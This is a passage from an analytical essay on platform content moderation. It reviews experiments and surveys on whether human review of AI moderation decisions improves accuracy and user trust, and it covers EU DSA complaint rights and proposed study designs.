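Agarwal and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Their participants chose their own pace and averaged 47 seconds per statement, close to the pace of reviewers at large platforms. They spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those for which its rating was completely uncertain. Part of that gap may exist because the statements rated as true were easier. Across all statements, showing the AI's assessment saved about four seconds per statement and barely changed the estimated quality of people's own judgement. But for statements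 the AI rated as probably false, showing the assessment lowered the estimated share that people would have judged correctly on their own by 2.7 percentage points.

Participants who used no outside sources were especially overconfident. A quota that leaves reviewers no time to look things up could therefore make them less accurate but no less certain. To test this, researchers would need to give similar reviewers different quotas and check their decisions on the same posts.

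### Can a duty of human review make things worse?

Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, people often cannot do the job the policies give them, because they follow an algorithm's bad advice or override its good advice. Second, the policies legitimise faulty systems. Having a human reviewer creates a false sense of security, which makes it easier for an agency to adopt a system it should have rejected. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the software can shift the blame to the reviewer.

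Green would require agencies to show that using an algorithm is appropriate at all, and that experiments support the kind of human oversight they propose. The public would then have to review and approve the plan through a democratic process before the agency could use the system.

The first of these steps would suit platforms better than the second. A welfare agency can decide not to use an algorithm, but a platform with billions of posts cannot moderate them without software, and a public vote on each new classifier would be impractical. Removing a duty of human review might let a platform cut its reviewers without having to show that users were no worse off, and it would not improve the software.

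Defenders of human review can blame its failures on how platforms organise it. A second reviewer who cannot see the first decision or the AI's answer is less likely to repeat mistakes in either. Experts can also audit samples and repair the system, as Griffin and Stallman propose. This is a reasonable reply, but defenders who make it partly concede Green's point, because a law that only requires a person to be involved does not ensure any of these measures. The DSA requires "appropriately qualified staff" for complaints, but not evidence that those staff catch errors.

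The evidence for these designs is uneven. The fact-checking experiment supports hiding the AI's answer only when the AI has already decided the cases it is confident about. When people had to decide every case, hiding it lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. The experiment did not test asking people to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, but the researchers calculated that the best possible formula for combining people's assessments with the AI's would reach 75.3% accuracy, hardly more than the 74.9% from dividing the cases. A blind second opinion might add more in moderation, where context matters, but that would have to be tested separately. Sample audits are still supported only by argument and arithmetic.

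A platform could test its own reviewers by adding past posts that the AI is known to have flagged wrongly to their queues, much as Sekwenz and colleagues planted errors in the AI's advice. It would also need to include correct flags, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected every flag would get a perfect score. Showing the flag to some reviewers and only the post to others would measure how much the flag influenced their decisions. Using old posts would avoid delaying decisions for current users, and the tests would add little work. If 100 reviewers each handled 700 posts a day and 1% of those were tests, they would make 700 test decisions a day.

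## Whether human review makes users trust moderation

A reviewer who corrects few of the software's mistakes might still be worth paying for if users accept moderation more readily when a person is involved. Studies of this question measure trust, perceived fairness and acceptance. Trust is a judgement about the decision-maker, such as whether it is honest and competent. Perceived fairness is a judgement about a decision or the process behind it. Acceptance is what users do afterwards, including whether they follow the rule, keep posting or leave. These measures can differ for the same user, who may think software is impartial but not trust it to understand a joke.

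### Three experiments from before ChatGPT

Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, showed 93 US Facebook users four moderation decisions each. The posts were real and sharply disputed, and involved possible hate speech, misinformation or incitement to violence. The researchers chose at random whether to describe each post as left up or taken down, and attributed the decision to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants then rated five statements about their satisfaction, trust, sense of fairness and support for that decision-maker. The ratings added up to a legitimacy score from 5 to 25.

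The expert panel scored 1.81 points higher than the algorithm and 1.68 points higher than the jury. But a platform cannot send millions of posts to a panel of experts, so the comparison between the algorithm and the contractor matters more in practice. The algorithm scored 0.78 points lower than the contractor, with a margin of error from about 2 points lower to 0.4 points higher. The sample was too small to show whether users prefer contractors to algorithms.

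Participants also named which of the four they found most and least trustworthy and impartial. Some named more than one, so the columns can total more than 100%.

| | Most trustworthy | Least trustworthy | Most impartial | Least impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid contractor | 14% | 35% | 9% | 46% |
| Algorithm | 30% | 34% | 51% | 13% |
| Expert panel | 41% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
| Jury of users | 28% | 27% | 18% | 36% |

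Half the participants considered the algorithm the most impartial, but about equal numbers called the algorithm and the contractor the least trustworthy. Participants worried that a contractor would apply personal biases and that an algorithm would miss context.

*Human vs. Machine*, a blog post from the moderation company Unitary, says that people who rated the algorithm highly tended to attach conditions, such as being able to appeal to a human. This example makes human appeals sound more important than the data suggest. Of the 28 people who found the algorithm most trustworthy, only two mentioned appeals to a human, while seven wanted the algorithm to be built fairly.

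A much larger experiment found almost no preference for human moderators. For *Common sense or censorship* (2021), Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues showed 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal a post containing either swearing or hate speech, followed by a notice that the platform had removed it. The experiment ran in April 2020. The notice named either a human moderator (John, in the American version) or an algorithm called ModerHate. Some notices gave no reason, some linked to the platform's guidelines and others gave a specific reason.

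When the post contained swearing and the notice gave no reason, trust in the human and the algorithm differed by only 0.07 points on a seven-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.18. Ratings of fairness and legitimacy were also nearly identical. This result is more informative than Pan and colleagues' because the sample was large enough to rule out a strong preference for a person in that situation. However, the posts clearly broke the rules, so participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. They were also bystanders who had lost nothing.

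*When AI moderates online content* (Molina and Sundar, 2022) tested AI, human and joint moderation on 676 people, using posts that contained hate speech or suicidal thoughts. It also varied whether the system flagged the post, whether it explained how it classified posts and whether participants could contribute. People trusted AI as much as human moderators. According to Penn State's *Users trust AI as much as humans for flagging problematic content*, those who associated machines with accuracy and objectivity trusted AI more, while those who thought of machines' inability to make subjective judgements trusted it less. Participants who could add words to the AI's list of terms for classifying posts trusted it as much as a human editor.

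Unitary reports that joint moderation earned more trust, but the paper's abstract does not mention this. The experiment had 18 versions, with about 38 people in each, so differences between individual versions are uncertain.

### Agreement with the outcome

Whether people liked the decision mattered far more than who made it. In Pan and colleagues' study, legitimacy scores were about 7.4 points higher when people strongly agreed with an outcome than when they strongly disagreed, a difference four times the gap between the expert panel and the algorithm. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) reports a similar result for people judging an algorithm that made a decision about them. A favourable outcome affected their ratings more than being told the algorithm was strongly biased against certain groups.

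Human review could therefore raise trust mostly by changing decisions. Suppose an appeal process turned one decision in ten from an outcome the user strongly opposed into one the user strongly supported:

Average gain in legitimacy = 0.1 × 7.4 = 0.74 points

The contractor outscored the algorithm by a similar amount, 0.78 points, though that difference may not be real. Choosing the right decisions to reverse could therefore improve a platform's reputation as much as telling every user that a person was involved.

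But human reviewers do not always bring decisions closer to what users want. In the OpenWeb comparison reported by Erasmus University Rotterdam, professionals were stricter than both the AI and the users, so adding professional review there could have led to more decisions that users disliked, even if those decisions applied the rules correctly. High trust is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, because a platform could also gain trust by enforcing its rules less.

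A preregistered experiment with 304 TikTok users in Indonesia and 303 in Pakistan also found that agreement with the outcome mattered most. *Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation* compared decisions by algorithms, human moderators, government agencies and civil society groups. Neither who made the decision nor the right to contest it had much direct effect. When users could contest an algorithm's decision, they considered it especially legitimate if they agreed with it, but much less so if they disagreed. This may be because offering an appeal reminds users that the decision could be wrong. If so, a right to complain could lower trust among the people it is meant to protect.

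### Content, explanations and prior views

The kind of post also affected fairness ratings more than the kind of moderator did. Gonçalves and colleagues found that people rated removing hate speech as fairer than removing swearing, by 1.24 points in the United States, 1.13 in the Netherlands and 0.80 in Portugal. The difference did not depend on whether a person or an algorithm had removed the post.

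An experiment by Ozanne and colleagues suggests that users' trust in AI moderation depends on how ambiguous the content is. They told nearly 400 people that they were testing a new social network, according to Newswise's *Users question AI's ability to moderate online harassment*. Participants saw either clear or ambiguous harassment, moderated by AI, other users or an unnamed source. According to the summary in *Lost in Moderation* (2025), they were more likely to question the AI's fairness and accountability when the harassment was ambiguous. This need not conflict with the experiment by Gonçalves and colleagues, which deliberately used posts that people recognised as hateful or profane. If users mostly doubt AI on unclear cases, a platform gains little trust by having people confirm the removal of obvious abuse.

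Explaining a moderation decision can reduce trust. In the experiment by Gonçalves and colleagues, a link to the guidelines lowered trust by 0.26 points compared with giving no reason, and made the outcome seem less fair, mainly when the moderator was an algorithm. A specific reason made the process seem more transparent but no fairer. It also removed the algorithm's small lead on transparency. With no reason, the algorithm scored 4.90 for transparency and the human moderator 4.66, while with a specific reason they scored 5.26 and 5.33.

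Psychologists who study courts and policing call a process procedurally just if people get a hearing, an explanation and respectful treatment. Katsaros, Kim and Tyler (2023), in *Online Content Moderation*, review the research and argue that platforms can build these features into automated decisions. Human review may improve trust partly through features that software could also provide, such as a text box where users can give their side of the story. This argument does not cover accountability, because a program cannot answer for a decision as a person can.

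Averages can also hide opposite preferences. In a related study by Molina and Sundar, conservatives and people who distrusted others were more likely to trust AI moderation. According to Penn State, the researchers suggested emphasising human involvement to users who view AI negatively and the machine's accuracy to those who view it positively. A platform that did this would have to describe the same process differently to different users, which seems a poor way to earn trust if users compare the descriptions.

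### Newer evidence, after language models

Nobody appears to have repeated the three early experiments with a moderator described as a modern language model. The results could change in either direction. The objection that software cannot follow context is weaker for language models, but people who have seen a chatbot make confident mistakes may be less likely to consider such a moderator impartial.

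The closest recent experiment concerns courts. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026), 264 people rated a legal decision by a human judge, an AI judge or the two together. They considered the AI judge's procedure and treatment of people less fair, but rated the joint decision about as highly as the human one. People evidently still care who judges them, even after years of using chatbots. A court case has much higher stakes than a deleted comment, so this finding is more relevant to account bans than to routine removals.

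The best recent evidence on acceptance comes from behaviour on Reddit. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, followed users after 11.8 million removal notices from 2021 to 2025. They sorted the moderators by username into bots, shared team accounts and personal accounts, which they presumed to be human. For each user, they estimated the probability of withdrawal (a sharp drop in posting) and of resistance (an unusually high rate of further removals). They then calculated compliance as the absence of both:

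Compliance = (1 − probability of withdrawal) × (1 − probability of resistance)

Users who heard from a bot had a compliance score 0.045 higher than those who heard from a personal account and 0.078 higher than those who heard from a team account. Their probability of withdrawal was 0.072 lower than in the personal account group and 0.085 lower than in the team account group. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take a bot's decision less personally, while an anonymous team leaves them with nobody to appeal to.

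Bots also handle more routine cases. About 55% of their notices concerned account problems, such as an account that was too new, compared with 15% of notices from personal accounts. A person who only has to wait a week before posting has little reason to leave. But the mix of cases does not fully explain the gap between bots and people, because the gap also appeared within each type of violation and was widest for harmful or illegal content. Communities that rely on bots may still differ from those that do not, and the username on a notice may not identify who made the decision.

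These results are evidence that automated moderation does not generally drive users away. They do not show that users think bots are fairer, since people may keep posting out of habit or because their friends are on the site. Many of Reddit's bots follow simple rules that users can read, so the findings may not apply to a language model whose reasoning nobody can see.

### After users contest a decision

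Offering an appeal may not improve users' opinion of a moderation system, even though this is the point at which human review should matter most to them. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment that tested several forms of appeal against unfavourable automated decisions. Compared with having no appeal, none of them made the decisions seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or gave participants a greater sense of control.

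Participants' written responses help to explain this. Some argued that the decision was wrong, but others objected to moderation itself, to the use of automation or to the system's inconsistency. A reviewer who can only uphold or reverse one decision cannot address those broader complaints. In a follow-up, *Contestability For Content Moderation*, Kristen Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues (2021) asked users to help design better ways of contesting decisions, and compassion was one of the themes that emerged.

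People who have lost an account have more at stake than participants in an experiment. Are's *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* examines users whose accounts or posts the platforms had removed, including activists, sex workers and sex educators. These users described serious obstacles to recovering their accounts or posts through automated appeals. Like the public comments to the Oversight Board, their reports cannot show how most appeals go, but they suggest that experiments with bystanders understate how much a human reply matters to someone who has lost an audience or an income.

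Offenders and complainants are often the same people. On Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, 64% of users whose content had been removed had also reported other people's content, according to *Psychology of Content Moderation*, a set of teaching slides about a 2025 study. The same person may want stricter moderation at one time and a more forgiving reviewer at another.

### Whether a legal right makes a difference

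*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analyses policy submissions on how people should be able to challenge algorithmic decisions. Many submitters called for human review, possibly because they distrusted algorithms, but few considered whether procedures designed to address human errors would suit algorithmic ones. A legal right to review can raise trust only if people know about it or benefit from using it, and most people in the EU do not know about it.

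On average, 20% of people in nine European countries had heard of the DSA by mid-2025, according to CEDMO, a Central European media research network. The figure was 28% in Hungary and 23% in Germany. Of the 25,024 people surveyed, more men (25%) than women (16%) had heard of it, EDMO reports. *Many users are unfamiliar with their rights on online platforms*, published by the Dutch consumer regulator ACM, describes similarly low awareness in studies the regulator commissioned between 2023 and 2025.

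*Are you aware of your rights online?*, from Finland's communications regulator Traficom, reports that 28% of Finnish consumers said in late 2025 that they knew their rights when a service removes or restricts content. That is slightly more than the 24% of Finns who told CEDMO they had heard of the DSA. Some people may know about the right but not the law's name, or may overestimate what they know. Probably even fewer know that platforms are not allowed to let software alone decide their complaint. Platforms contribute to the problem, since only 44% of Finns whose content had been removed or restricted said they had received a justification.

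Those who do use their rights have very different experiences. Platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). But when HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse, tested the system by reporting illegal posts, its success rate in internal complaints fell from 24% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025, according to Arimont's parliamentary question *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026). If outcomes shape trust as strongly as the experiments suggest, a user whose post is restored and a victim whose complaint fails will draw opposite conclusions about the same right.

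No published study appears to have compared users' trust with and without a legal requirement for human review. A simple survey across countries would be misleading. In 2020, before the DSA existed, participants in the experiment by Gonçalves and colleagues trusted moderators more in the Netherlands (by 0.28 points) and Portugal (by 0.52 points) than in the United States, so a similar gap today might have nothing to do with the law. In China, a survey of 500 users of the social network Weibo found that those who considered its reporting system fair and transparent were more willing to take part in moderation (*Users' perception of media content and content moderation*). A survey in one country cannot show whether China's reviewer quotas contributed to that.

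A better study could start in the UK, where the law lets software decide complaints. A platform would have both a person and a model judge each complaint. When they agreed, the reply would mention only one of them, chosen at random. Every reply would be true and the outcome would be the same either way, so any difference in trust would come from which reviewer the reply mentioned. When they disagreed, the platform could choose at random whose decision to follow, which would show how much trust depends on the changed outcomes. Researchers would survey the users and track their posting for several months, much as the Nextdoor study linked survey answers to users' activity.

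The number of people needed depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. For the usual 80% chance of finding a real difference:

People per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

Trust ratings in the experiment by Gonçalves and colleagues had a standard deviation of 1.29, so detecting a difference of 0.2 points would take about 670 people per group. A large platform receives that many complaints quickly.

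To isolate the effect of the law, the platform could run a second test in the EU, where a person would be involved in every complaint. Half of the replies would say only that qualified staff had supervised the decision, and the other half would add that EU law requires this. If users who were told about the law trusted the platform more, the legal guarantee would have value to users beyond the review itself.
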